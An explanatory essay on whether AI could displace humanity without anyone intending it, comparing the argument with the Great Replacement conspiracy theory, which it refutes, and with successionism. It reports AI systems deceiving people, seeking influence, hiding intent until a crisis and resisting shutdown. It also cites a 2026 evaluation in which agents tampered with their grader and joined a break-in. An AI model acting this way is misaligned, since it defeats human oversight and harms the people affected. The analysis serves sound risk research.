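# Could AI Displace Humanity Without Anyone Intending It?

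## What would it mean for AI to replace humanity without anyone intending it?

Companies and governments already hand some of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Several researchers argue that AI systems might come to do nearly all the work and make nearly all the important decisions, that people might lose their say over what happens to them, and that the human population might eventually fall, possibly to zero. This could happen if engineers, managers, voters and ministers each made choices that seemed sensible to them but together led to an outcome none of them intended.

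Most current AI systems are built on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training process that adjusts them repeatedly until the model scores well on some measure, so nobody decides directly how the finished model reaches its answers. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their computers allow. An AI agent is a model set to work on a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser and little supervision between steps. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. It also points out that copies with the same weights share the same faults, so one failure can affect all of them at once.

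Some writers use "alignment" to mean the degree to which an AI system does what people intend, and others use it to mean the degree to which the system benefits them. A sales program that does exactly what its owner asked is aligned with the owner in the first sense, but it may leave customers worse off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and applies the word to economies and states as well as software. Lo and Zhao count a copy of an AI system as aligned when it spends some of its resources on a service to people instead of on making more copies of itself, whatever its designers intended.

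### From Butler's letter to the present

The idea is older than computers. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler proposed that machines evolve because people keep and improve the useful ones, much as natural selection shapes animals and plants. In doing so, people breed their own successors. Butler expected the machines to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. He still called for every machine to be destroyed at once, and wrote that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun. In *Artificial Life* (1991), the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin thought that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. These organisms could redesign themselves and pass the improvements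 directly to their offspring, so they would change much faster than animals do. Farmer and Belin expected economic and political pressure to push these organisms to human levels of sophistication and perhaps into competition with people. They feared self-reproducing weapons most, because a later agreement to dismantle them might come too late. But the idea of a successor also appealed to them, and they wrote that a good one could be humanity's finest creation.

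Later writers mostly start from ordinary commercial software. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described how people could lose control without a sudden machine revolt, and Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, described a "production web" of automated companies that outgrows its human customers. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers can favour AI systems that preserve themselves and gather resources. Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry in 2025 from the economy to governments and culture. The work of 2026 is more varied. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects patterns in everyday chatbot use to the loss of human influence across a society, while *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms that the gradual scenarios rely on. Also in 2026, Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of Butler's guess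 about kindness.

### Losing influence and losing lives

"Replace" can refer to two outcomes. Displacement of agency means people lose effective influence over the economy, the state and culture, whether or not their number falls. Displacement of population means the number of living people falls, possibly to zero, because of what AI systems do or the resources they use.

Influence is the harder of the two to pin down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of "loss of control" rarely define control. It proposes that people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. Power over things is not enough, since a farmer with a large harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. By this definition, enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any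 AI system gaining it. The paper also cites Bales (2024), who distinguishes three outcomes, only the first of which looks much like films about AI: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where people merely lose the power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the main part in settling humanity's future.

People could be rich and have no influence. Kulveit and colleagues call a version of this relative disempowerment. In that version, wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people live well on dividends or state payments. AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to build and buy, and most economic activity ends up serving purposes that no person cares about. The number of people need not change. Butler had pictured much the same arrangement, in which humans would live like well-kept horses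 and dogs and would probably be better off.

The reverse case, in which AI displaces much of the population but leaves people in control, gets less attention. Suppose AI companions turn out to be so agreeable that many people never start a family, and the population halves over a few generations. The remaining people could still own the companies, elect the governments and ban the companions if they chose to. They could also decide whether to increase the population again.

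Evidence for extinction is therefore weak evidence for permanent disempowerment, and vice versa. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs its own argument because people live in many places and in different circumstances, and some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. They also set a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment, which is that people have no realistic way back. Handing decisions to machines does not meet that standard as long as people keep real decision rights, have alternatives to turn to and can revise the arrangement.

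### Three kinds of cause

The most familiar explanation for a catastrophe is that someone planned it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a malicious person who uses a capable model to help make a biological weapon and then releases the weapon. But Chin also says that the security term "threat modelling" presupposes a threat actor, and that some risks from AI have no clear one.

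In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control in pursuit of their own goals, without any person telling them to. Christiano explains how training could produce such goals. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence for itself would score well because good performance is a good way to get more responsibility. It would stay useful and look harmless until some crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. It would then no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems like this. Agents have pursued goals nobody assigned in at least one case, though on a far smaller scale than taking over a country. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling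 or tampering with the system that graded them, and some 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

Undirected replacement also lacks a human instigator, and it does not require a scheming machine. It results from many separate choices, none of which aims at it. Christiano illustrates this with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people actually have. A police force might adopt AI tools to reduce reported crime and complaints, and improve them by trial and error. In the long run, hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining would work best, and the figures would look excellent. If companies, investors and legislators do the same with profits, returns and approval ratings, human judgment gradually stops guiding what happens, even though each of them only wanted better numbers.

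The border between AI takeover and undirected replacement is blurry, as Christiano concedes, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a system is pursuing a bad measure or has stopped pursuing the measure at all. A sceptic can argue that undirected replacement is always a disguised failure of alignment, since an owner whose AI system truly served them would have it change course well before the harm arrived. But owners may want to change course and be unable to do so without falling behind competitors. A board might prefer to review every decision its AI system makes, find that the reviews slow the company down, and tell the system to go ahead without them, while wishing that all companies would keep such reviews. The system would still be obeying its instructions perfectly. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on how much companies would lose by holding back, which is more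 a question about economics than about software.

### How people can decide everything and intend none of it

People can make decisions all along the way to a result that none of them intended. A short story by Critch illustrates this. Two countries each develop AI to watch the other's weapons and deter an attack. Both announce that they will answer any attack with total retaliation. One day a detection system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one version, the retaliation is automatic. In the other, human officers read the false report and carry out their standing orders. The people in this second version built the system, wrote the orders and fired the weapons, but they were all trying to prevent a war.

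People intend what they are trying to achieve with an act, not necessarily everything that follows once other people's acts are added. Critch quotes an example from the research group AI Impacts in which Bob uses an AI system that serves him well in the short run but has other aims in the long run: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future." Bob wanted the business, though he may have had an inkling about the future. Calling an outcome unintended means only that nobody was aiming for it. People can still foresee it, dislike it, contribute to it anyway and deserve some blame.

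Competition explains why people might go on contributing to humanity's replacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their positions to those who do not. If they are right, a manager who refuses to automate will eventually be replaced by one who agrees to, and the company will automate anyway. This is a strong claim, and it will not hold equally everywhere, because a hospital or a court faces less of this pressure than a trading firm.

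### The removal test

Critch calls a process of this sort a "robust agent-agnostic process". It involves many agents and has a strong tendency to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different moments, and the group still arrives. Critch suspects that any such robustness comes from a control loop, meaning feedback that pushes the process back on course after a disturbance. In an economy, competition provides this feedback, because when one firm slows down, faster ones take its customers.

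His definition suggests testing whether the outcome would still occur if any one participant were removed or replaced. A lone attacker's use of a biological weapon would not. Switching off a single power-seeking AI system ends the danger, unless the usual training methods keep producing more systems like it. If a thousand firms each automate to keep up with the rest, removing any one of them makes little difference.

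The test has limits. In the story of the two countries, automatic systems can replace the officers and the war still happens, but if one country disappears there is no war. Each participant matters more when there are fewer of them, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The race between them might not carry on unchanged if one of the leaders dropped out. The test also cannot show whether anyone intended the outcome. A disciplined political movement can lose any of its members, replace them and carry on with its plan. Calling a replacement undirected therefore requires showing both that the outcome would still happen without any one participant and that none of the participants is aiming at it.

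A robust outcome can still be avoided. Critch observes that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. Similarly, shutting down or realigning one AI system or company may achieve little, while changing the conditions they all face could achieve a lot. He thinks both kinds of effort are worthwhile and adds that some robust processes are good for people.

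### What the full argument has to establish

Sienicki and Sienicki draw catastrophes as chains of arrows and demand a separate argument for each arrow. For the claim that AI could replace humanity entirely, with no one intending it, the chain looks roughly like this:

1. No group of people is working to bring the replacement about. If one is, the problem is a plot, and the remedy is to stop the plotters.
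2. Some lasting pressure favours AI systems that take over from people. It could be selection among the systems themselves, or competition between firms that find AI cheaper than workers. Either would do.
3. AI systems stop depending on people. As long as they need human help to recover from failures, to spread and to get electricity and chips, harm to people is also harm to them.
4. Governments and culture, which serve people partly because they need them, do not step in to restore the balance.
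5. The loss of influence turns into a loss of lives, and continues until nobody is left.
6. People do not notice in time, or they notice and cannot stop it.

Displacement of agency doesn't require the fifth claim, and on Butler's picture it doesn't require the third either, since his machines rule while they still depend on their human attendants. Extinction requires nearly all of the claims, so any consistent set of estimates makes it less likely than displacement. How much less likely depends on how the claims are related. If each of the six had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 26%. They are probably not independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which grow rich from AI will use the money to influence policy and public opinion, so if the second claim is true, the fourth becomes more likely, and simple multiplication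 gives too low a figure. A safeguard that made several of the claims less likely at once would lower it.

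## How does this differ from claims that people are being replaced on purpose?

The word "replacement" is already associated with the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with non-white immigrants. The argument about AI instead depends on the claim that no group of people is working to bring the replacement about. But some people openly say they would like AI to succeed humanity, so the argument has to account for them.

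### What Renaud Camus claims

The French writer Renaud Camus popularised the phrase "great replacement" in his 2011 book *Le Grand Remplacement*. He divides the people of France into "the replaced", the native French, and "the replacing" peoples, mainly from Africa and the Middle East. He blames a "replacist" elite, which he locates in the French government, the European Union and the United Nations. Younis (2026) reports in *Lineages of a conspiracy* that Camus calls the process "counter-colonisation" and holds governments of both left and right responsible. A 2019 profile in The Nation, *How Gay Icon Renaud Camus Became the Ideologue of White Supremacy*, quotes another of his names for those he blames, the "Davocracy". He uses it to mean rule by managers, technology and finance, after Davos, the Swiss town where the World Economic Forum meets.

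Camus says the idea came to him in the 1990s, while writing a travel guide to the Hérault in southern France. He saw some veiled Muslim women outside an old stone church and felt they did not belong there. He told The Nation he could recall nothing concrete about them. The idea has older roots. In his bestseller *La France juive* (1886), Édouard Drumont blamed a Jewish plot for the ruin of France, and in 1995 the neo-Nazi David Lane accused Western governments of trying to make white people extinct. Camus mostly gave Muslims the role Drumont had given Jews, although many white supremacists in the United States still say Jews are behind the immigration.

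Younis looks further back, to the science of population that developed alongside the English and French colonies. William Petty, one of its founders, went to Ireland with Cromwell's army, surveyed confiscated land for redistribution and hoped to turn the Irish into English. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin proposed increasing the world's white population through settlement and immigration control. Younis reads Camus as reversing colonial history, so that the people with more power imagine themselves as the conquered. That helps explain the theory's appeal, but a belief with an ugly history can still be true, so the theory has to be refuted on other grounds.

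The evidence against Camus's replacement theory comes from demography and the history of migration. Estimates of the Muslim share of France's population in 2017 run from 8.8% to 12.5%, far from replacement. The geographer Landis MacKellar objects that Camus treats even third- and fourth-generation descendants of immigrants as not French. The Nation adds that the white France he imagines has never existed in his lifetime. France had one of the most ethnically diverse populations in Western Europe throughout the twentieth century, and large changes came with decolonisation in the 1960s and 1970s. Scholars dismiss the alleged plot as a misreading of population statistics that rests on a racist view of who counts as European.

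The theory has helped to motivate mass murder. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, after posting a manifesto called "The Great Replacement". In May 2022 an 18-year-old killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. In his manifesto, he complained of low white birth rates and mass immigration, and called the combination white genocide. Camus condemned the Christchurch killings but told a reporter the next day that he did not resent the attention they brought to his argument. He has never needed to call for violence himself, because anyone who believes that immigrants are the instrument of a genocide can conclude that violence against them is justified.

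### Share and number

Much of the theory's force comes from confusing a group's share of the population with its size. A group's share doesn't show whether it has lost members. Suppose group A has 80 members and group B has 20. If B grows to 80 while A stays the same, A's share falls from 80% to 50%, but A has lost no members. If instead A shrinks to 40 and B to 10, A's share is still 80%, although half of A's members are gone.

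The result also depends on who counts as a member of A. If 20 of the 60 new people in B have one parent from A, counting them as A makes A's share 100 out of 160, or 62.5%. Camus's way of counting leaves them in B, along with their children and grandchildren.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. The world has roughly 8 billion people. If companies ran 72 billion copies of AI systems, people would make up only 10% of the total, even though their number hadn't fallen. AI systems are also harder to count than people, because a single model may hold a thousand conversations at once, and it's unclear whether that is one system or a thousand. The agents in OpenAI's mathematical experiment would have outnumbered the people of a small town, but their number was a poor measure of how much influence either group had.

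The number of AI copies would matter for displacement of agency if it gave them influence, for instance if copies could vote or drown out people's comments on a proposed law. Otherwise it makes more sense to ask who owns things and who makes the decisions. Eight billion people would have more influence directing 72 billion copies than they would after handing everything over to one.

The example assumes that B's growth takes nothing from A. If AI systems took electricity or farmland that people needed, A's number could fall as well as its share. A claim that A's number is falling needs separate evidence, because A's share would fall either way.

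### The two accounts side by side

| | Great Replacement | Undirected AI replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A "replacist" elite in governments, international bodies and finance | Developers, companies, governments and customers, acting separately |
| Intent | To replace white Europeans | To earn more, save effort or keep up with rivals |
| Mechanism | Immigration and differences in birth rates, which the elite supposedly arranges | Competition and delegation, in which those who keep people in charge fall behind |
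| Who loses their place | White Europeans, to other people | People in general, to AI systems |
| Evidence | Migration is real, but the plot is not | Companies do hand work and decisions to AI; permanent loss of influence is a forecast, and extinction a more speculative one |
| What would refute it | Ordinary motives explain the migration, and no plan exists | Organisations that keep people in charge hold their own for many years, or people regularly take decisions back |
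| Remedy | Keep people out or expel them | Change the rules and incentives for everyone who builds or uses AI |

Migration itself is closer to the right-hand column than to Camus's account. *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration* (2026), an article in Townhall, a conservative outlet that wants much less immigration, attributes migration to the gap in wealth between countries and to employers who want cheap labour. A worker moves for better pay and a farmer hires him, and neither is trying to change the make-up of a country. The elite in Camus's theory adds nothing to this explanation, because the farmer would still want his crop picked if every official Camus suspects resigned.

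The two arguments are similar in form, but the outcomes differ. However much migration changes a country's population, people still own its businesses, run its schools and choose its government. The AI argument is about a world in which people might do none of these things.

### Could the AI argument be just as hard to refute?

Camus has said the Great Replacement needs no definition because it is a phenomenon, not a concept. A claim with no definition is very hard to prove wrong, and some versions of the AI argument come close to the same fault. In Christiano's account of AI takeover, a system that seeks influence behaves well until a crisis, so good behaviour is no evidence against it. If a company keeps its staff, a defender of the argument can reply that competition hasn't had time to take effect. If a law protects people's role, the defender can reply that rich companies will eventually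 get it repealed. Any of these replies may be correct, but someone who accepts all of them in advance no longer lets any evidence count against the argument.

It is also easy to talk about "AI" as if it were a foreign people with one will. The Battleground's *The Great Replacement Fallacy* (2023) notes that descriptions of AI's power can sound a lot like fantasies about Jews controlling the stock market and the media. Unintended displacement doesn't require a single hidden power, since it would happen through competing systems with different owners, but a reader who wants someone to blame can easily imagine such a power.

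The best protection is to say beforehand what would count against the argument. Suppose one group of hospitals requires a doctor to decide every treatment, while another leaves the decision to software that is at least as accurate. If competition works as the argument supposes, the first group should lose patients or money to the second. If the first group is still doing well after ten years, competition in medicine is too weak to push doctors out. That result alone would prove little, because a hospital can survive on subsidies or a good reputation, but the same result across many industries would seriously weaken the argument.

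A prediction of extinction is harder to test this way, since nobody would be around to confirm it. The evidence has to come from the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems still need people and whether governments can change course. The record on those steps is short so far, which is a good reason for modest confidence. By contrast, anyone can already check Camus's claims about France.

### Where the two vocabularies meet

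Camus himself included machines in the theory. *Renaud Camus' Great Replacement* (Renn, 2025) quotes a passage in which he describes "replacism" as a tendency to replace everything with a standardised, interchangeable double. His examples include mothers replaced by surrogate mothers, the countryside by the "universal suburb", men and women by robots, and finally humanity by "posthumanity". Elsewhere he calls this "global replacism" and blames it on industrialisation and the loss of spiritual life and culture.

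Camus blames an elite as well as industrial standardisation. Standardisation alone would make his theory an undirected one, because factory owners might make everything interchangeable simply because interchangeable parts are cheap, with no thought of replacing a people. He also puts immigrants on the same list as imitation goods. The Nation points out that this makes sense only if migrants are somehow fake, copies of an original that they can't understand. But an Algerian nurse in Lyon is a real nurse, not a substitute for one as a robot might be.

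The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the language of immigration for a different purpose at Davos on 20 January 2026, in a session the World Economic Forum published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He told the audience that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants were millions of AIs, able to travel at the speed of light without visas. People who worry about human immigrants say they take jobs, change the culture and may be politically disloyal. Harari said he wasn't sure this was true of all human immigrants, but that it would definitely be true of the AI ones. He expected AI systems to be loyal to a company or government abroad, most probably in the United States or China, and remarked that the United States urges other countries to shut out human immigrants but welcome American AI.

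The phrase is a useful reminder that governments can set terms of entry, and Harari mainly asked them to decide soon whether to recognise AI systems as legal persons. The Christian Post's report, *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026), records his warning that one country might grant legal personhood to millions of AIs, which could then run millions of companies. Other countries would have to deal with those companies whether or not they agreed. The point about loyalty is also reasonable, although it describes dependence on a foreign supplier better than immigration. A ministry that runs its benefits system on an American company's model has the same problem as a country that buys all its gas from a neighbour.

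The comparison between immigrants and AI fails at the point that matters most for replacement, because immigrants need a world that suits people. They need food, homes, clean air and doctors, so a country that provides these for its citizens is already doing much of what immigrants want from it. They marry into local families and have children, and after a few generations many of their descendants could not say which side of Camus's line they belong on. They grow old and depend on the young. An AI system has none of these needs or family ties, so it lacks these reasons to keep the world suitable for people. It also doesn't decide to cross a border. Local companies and governments install it, so their purchases largely determine how much of it a country takes in.

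The phrase "AI immigrants" also has a drawback. Harari is careful about human immigrants, but a listener who already fears them may hear only that those fears were justified. If the phrase frightens him because of the word "immigrants", he has learned nothing about AI from it.

In the same discussion, Harari told a legend that fits AI takeover better than undirected replacement. A king of the Britons hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, and saw that the country was rich and its people were weak and divided. The king had intended only to win a war, but the mercenaries now wanted the country and deliberately took it.

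Other writers redirect the conspiracy theory at AI. Kendi (2026), in *Black and Brown People Are Not Coming to Replace You*, answers the racial fear by naming unregulated AI as the real replacement. This has some force as a reply to scapegoating, since it points people who fear for their livelihoods to a different cause. *The Battleground* goes further and argues that believers in the Great Replacement are wrong about who is behind it and who will replace them, but right that a larger replacement is under way. That concedes too much, because the believers' evidence consists of counts of immigrants and their children, which have no bearing on AI.

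Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist at the Manhattan Institute, wants to use replacement by machines to stop replacement by migrants. Townhall reports his slogan, "Accelerate robots, decelerate migration." He reasons that if robots could do work that pays $15 to $20 an hour, farms and hotels would stop lobbying for migrant labour. But a robot that undercuts a migrant fruit picker also undercuts a citizen who would pick fruit for the same wage, and employers have no reason to limit automation to jobs that pay $20 an hour or less.

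### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that this would be good. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to restrain it, even if people go extinct. The view dates back at least to *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to outgrow their parents.

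The most active promoter now is Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who interviews scientists and philosophers about what he calls a "worthy successor" and held a symposium of that name in 2025. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sums up Faggella's position as a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro, who once held a similar view, describes its supporters as a small but growing chorus. The programme notes for The Trajectory's *If they're conscious, we should step aside* present one of Faggella's guests, the astronomer Martin Rees, as believing that the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a richer future, not to lose the human species. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, so the condition in that title can't be checked.

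Some successionists argue that nothing about human biology is special. If what matters is intelligence, experience or the capacity to do good, they say, then a machine with more of it should count for more. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price in which Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. When asked whether he could accept AI wiping out humanity, Sutton said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

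A milder proposal would leave people alive but hand their important decisions to AI systems, which in this report's terms is displacement of agency without displacement of population. The research group Forethought sets out a case for doing this because AI systems would make those decisions much better. It prefers systems that can revise their values after careful reflection, because permanently fixing values close to today's human values would probably miss almost everything of value. It also considers the objections that people would lose their say in these decisions and that the AI systems might arrive at moral views people find repellent.

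The comparison with children doesn't fully support Sutton's argument. Parents can't switch off a child, but a grown child lives under laws that also protect the parents, and hardly anyone thinks children are entitled to kill them. Parents also share a way of life with their children, who usually want some of it to continue. The essay *why i am not a successionist* makes a related argument about descent. Humans evolved from apes, and the author sees nothing wrong with humanity gradually changing into something else. It would be different if chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and kind, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The author accepts that a good successor would be worth building if extinction were nearly certain, but rejects choosing one over human descendants. Successionists can call this favouritism, but many people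 would reply that wanting one's own grandchildren to exist is a good enough reason on its own.

Even a convinced successionist should dislike undirected replacement. Faggella wants a *worthy* successor, and Rees requires that it be conscious. Competition between companies rewards systems that cut costs and win customers, whether or not they are worthy or conscious. Such a system might have no experiences and care about nothing that Moravec would recognise in a child. Getting a worthy successor would require someone to choose it deliberately and keep competitors from releasing something worse first.

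Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label for another reason. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from the human species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of people like themselves. They hope to merge with machines or copy their minds onto computers. This raises the same boundary problem as the share-and-number example, because whether humanity has been lost depends on whether uploaded minds count as part of it. The answer might matter little to people who declined the procedure if they were pushed aside either way.

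### Would replacement depend on its supporters?

Successionists can look like the plotters that Camus never found, but they hold their unusual opinion in public. Sutton explained his views to a newspaper in Price's essay, and Faggella puts his interviews online. Landymore's article about that essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, still describes their hope as secret. Whether their opinion drives events is a separate question. The removal test, in which we suppose that all of them left the field tomorrow, helps answer it.

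Companies would probably go on building more capable AI systems even if nobody wanted to replace people, because most of the people building them seem to have other motives. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her that this was not his "preferred outcome", but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed and was more afraid of everyone dying. He is helping to build superintelligence anyway. One conversation is weak evidence, but Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco.

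In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz collects similar testimony about plans to let AI systems take charge ("handoverism"). The researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject such plans and want people to keep control. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says that organisations end up speeding up the handover whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handing over control is a bad answer but don't have a better one. If he is right, the successionists' departure would change the tone of the debate more than its direction.

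The test is less reassuring when applied to people with power. So few companies are at the frontier that the convictions of one owner or chief executive could matter a good deal. In October 2026 Musk, who owns one of these companies, called humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He added that spreading superintelligence to the stars would count as success. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, concluded that Musk was ready to let machines replace people. A one-sentence post is weak evidence for that conclusion. But if several people in his position did want replacement, they could refuse the agreements that might stop it, and it would no longer be useful to call the outcome undirected.

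Successionism may also be a result of AI development rather than a cause of it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that building a technology one believes to be dangerous is painful, and that ideas which present the danger as heroic, desirable or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. If so, new successionists would appear even if the current ones left. This might explain why people come to hold the belief, but it leaves open whether they are wrong. Critics could as easily say that fear of AI spreads because frightening stories do. Still, the argument suggests that successionism could matter without causing replacement, by making people who notice the danger less willing to act on it.

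## Can selection favour AI systems that crowd people out?

If replacement would probably happen even without its supporters, something else must drive it. One candidate is natural selection, in which variants that leave more copies gradually make up more of a population. Butler guessed in 1863 that machines would evolve this way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) developed the idea into an argument with explicit premises, and the philosophers and biologists who have replied to him mostly dispute those premises.

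His argument doesn't depend on the better-known idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up that idea as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. He points out that natural selection, by contrast, has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in software too.

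### From three conditions to selfish machines

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together are enough for natural selection, none of which requires DNA or even life. Individuals in a population must differ, later individuals must tend to resemble the ones they derive from, and some variants must spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions easily. A bank, an army and a hospital want different things from a model, so each will adapt its own. Developers reuse the code, data and training methods of earlier models, so new models resemble old ones. Developers also improve the products that sell and copy those of their rivals. He gives web browsers as an example. Users left Internet Explorer for faster and safer browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the technology that underlies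 Chrome.

The selection pressure comes from competition between companies and between militaries. Hendrycks illustrates this with a story in which a company's AI agent writes good advertisements for a year, so the company stops checking them. The company then gives the agent broader instructions, access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. In the story, companies that insist on checking everything fall behind.

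Selfish traits win in this argument because they give an agent more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. Similarly, an agent that a company's daily operations depend on is more likely to still be running in five years than one that is easy to switch off. Animals do evolve to help one another, mainly when they are related or can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from AI systems much more capable than humans.

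His historical evidence is weaker than his logic. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later programs taught themselves to play, and large language models picked up abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This shows that developers will give up some understanding of a system for better performance, but not that self-preservation or deceit has spread from one generation of models to the next.

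Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads a system's information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job will often qualify, as would a combine harvester. So part of the claim that selection favours AI over humans is just that employers buy machines when they are cheaper. The more alarming part, that the winning systems will deceive people and resist being switched off, needs separate evidence.

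### A ten per cent advantage

A small advantage can go a long way. Suppose customers use two variants of an AI agent, and B makes up 1% of the copies while A makes up the rest. B spreads 10% faster per cycle, perhaps because it is slightly worse at explaining how to cancel a subscription. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and each cycle multiplies them by 1.1:

odds of B after n cycles = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

After 50 cycles, 1.1ⁿ is about 117, so the odds are 117 to 99 and B has about 54% of the copies. After 100 cycles, it has more than 99%. Neither variant wants anything, and the customers never chose to have more agents that explain cancellations badly.

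B's share grows slowly at first. If the share is p, one cycle raises it by 0.1 × p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.1p). The increase is about a tenth of a percentage point when B has 1% of the copies, and 2.4 points when it has half. Starting from 1%, B has only about 2.6% after ten cycles. The formula is a special case of the Price equation, which Hendrycks relies on to extend natural selection beyond biology. If copying is exact, the equation gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and the rate of spread, divided by the average rate of spread.

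The result depends heavily on nobody interfering. If people deleted one in eleven copies of B every cycle, its advantage would disappear, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. A modest effort would therefore be enough, provided people could tell the two variants apart and kept deleting copies. The length of a cycle also matters. Fifty cycles take about seven weeks if each lasts a day, and nearly seventeen years if each lasts the four months between new releases.

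The calculation covers shares rather than total numbers, and it does not include people. B would crowd people out only if it used up something they need or took over something they do.

### What counts as an offspring?

In the example, the individuals are copies and their offspring are further copies. AI development fits this pattern less neatly. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights, so unless their owners adapt them differently, selection has no variation to act on. The individual might instead be a lineage, meaning a family of systems that share weights or a training recipe. But then the population is small, a generation takes months, and an offspring can combine parts from several parents, including a competitor's systems.

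In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. A single product may consist of dozens of models that run for a short task and then stop. Boudry concludes that a deployed model has no stake in whether it deceives anyone, because deception does not affect its future spread.

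That goes too far, because genes aren't whole organisms either, and selection among them still produced animals that fight to stay alive. A training recipe whose models keep customers happy is more likely to be used again, even if each copy runs for only a minute. If flattery or concealment helps keep customers happy, selection will favour recipes that produce it. Drexler's point does show where to look for selection, though, which in most cases is in the decisions of developers and buyers.

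Training is a kind of selection, since it keeps whatever scores well. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts all the weights of one model in small steps rather than making many models compete. Buyers then choose among the finished models. People set the criteria at both stages, but these may not capture what they want. Hendrycks notes that human raters reward answers they believe to be true. A model that knows more than its raters can sometimes get a better score by telling them what they expect to hear.

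### Breeding for docility

The most developed reply to this argument compares AI systems with dogs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. People often killed dogs that attacked them or kept such dogs from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will happen, and a narrower one, selection without human guidance, to predict what it will produce.

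On this view, the important question is who controls reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. By that measure, AI systems are much more domesticated than cats. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and made slightly different copies of itself.

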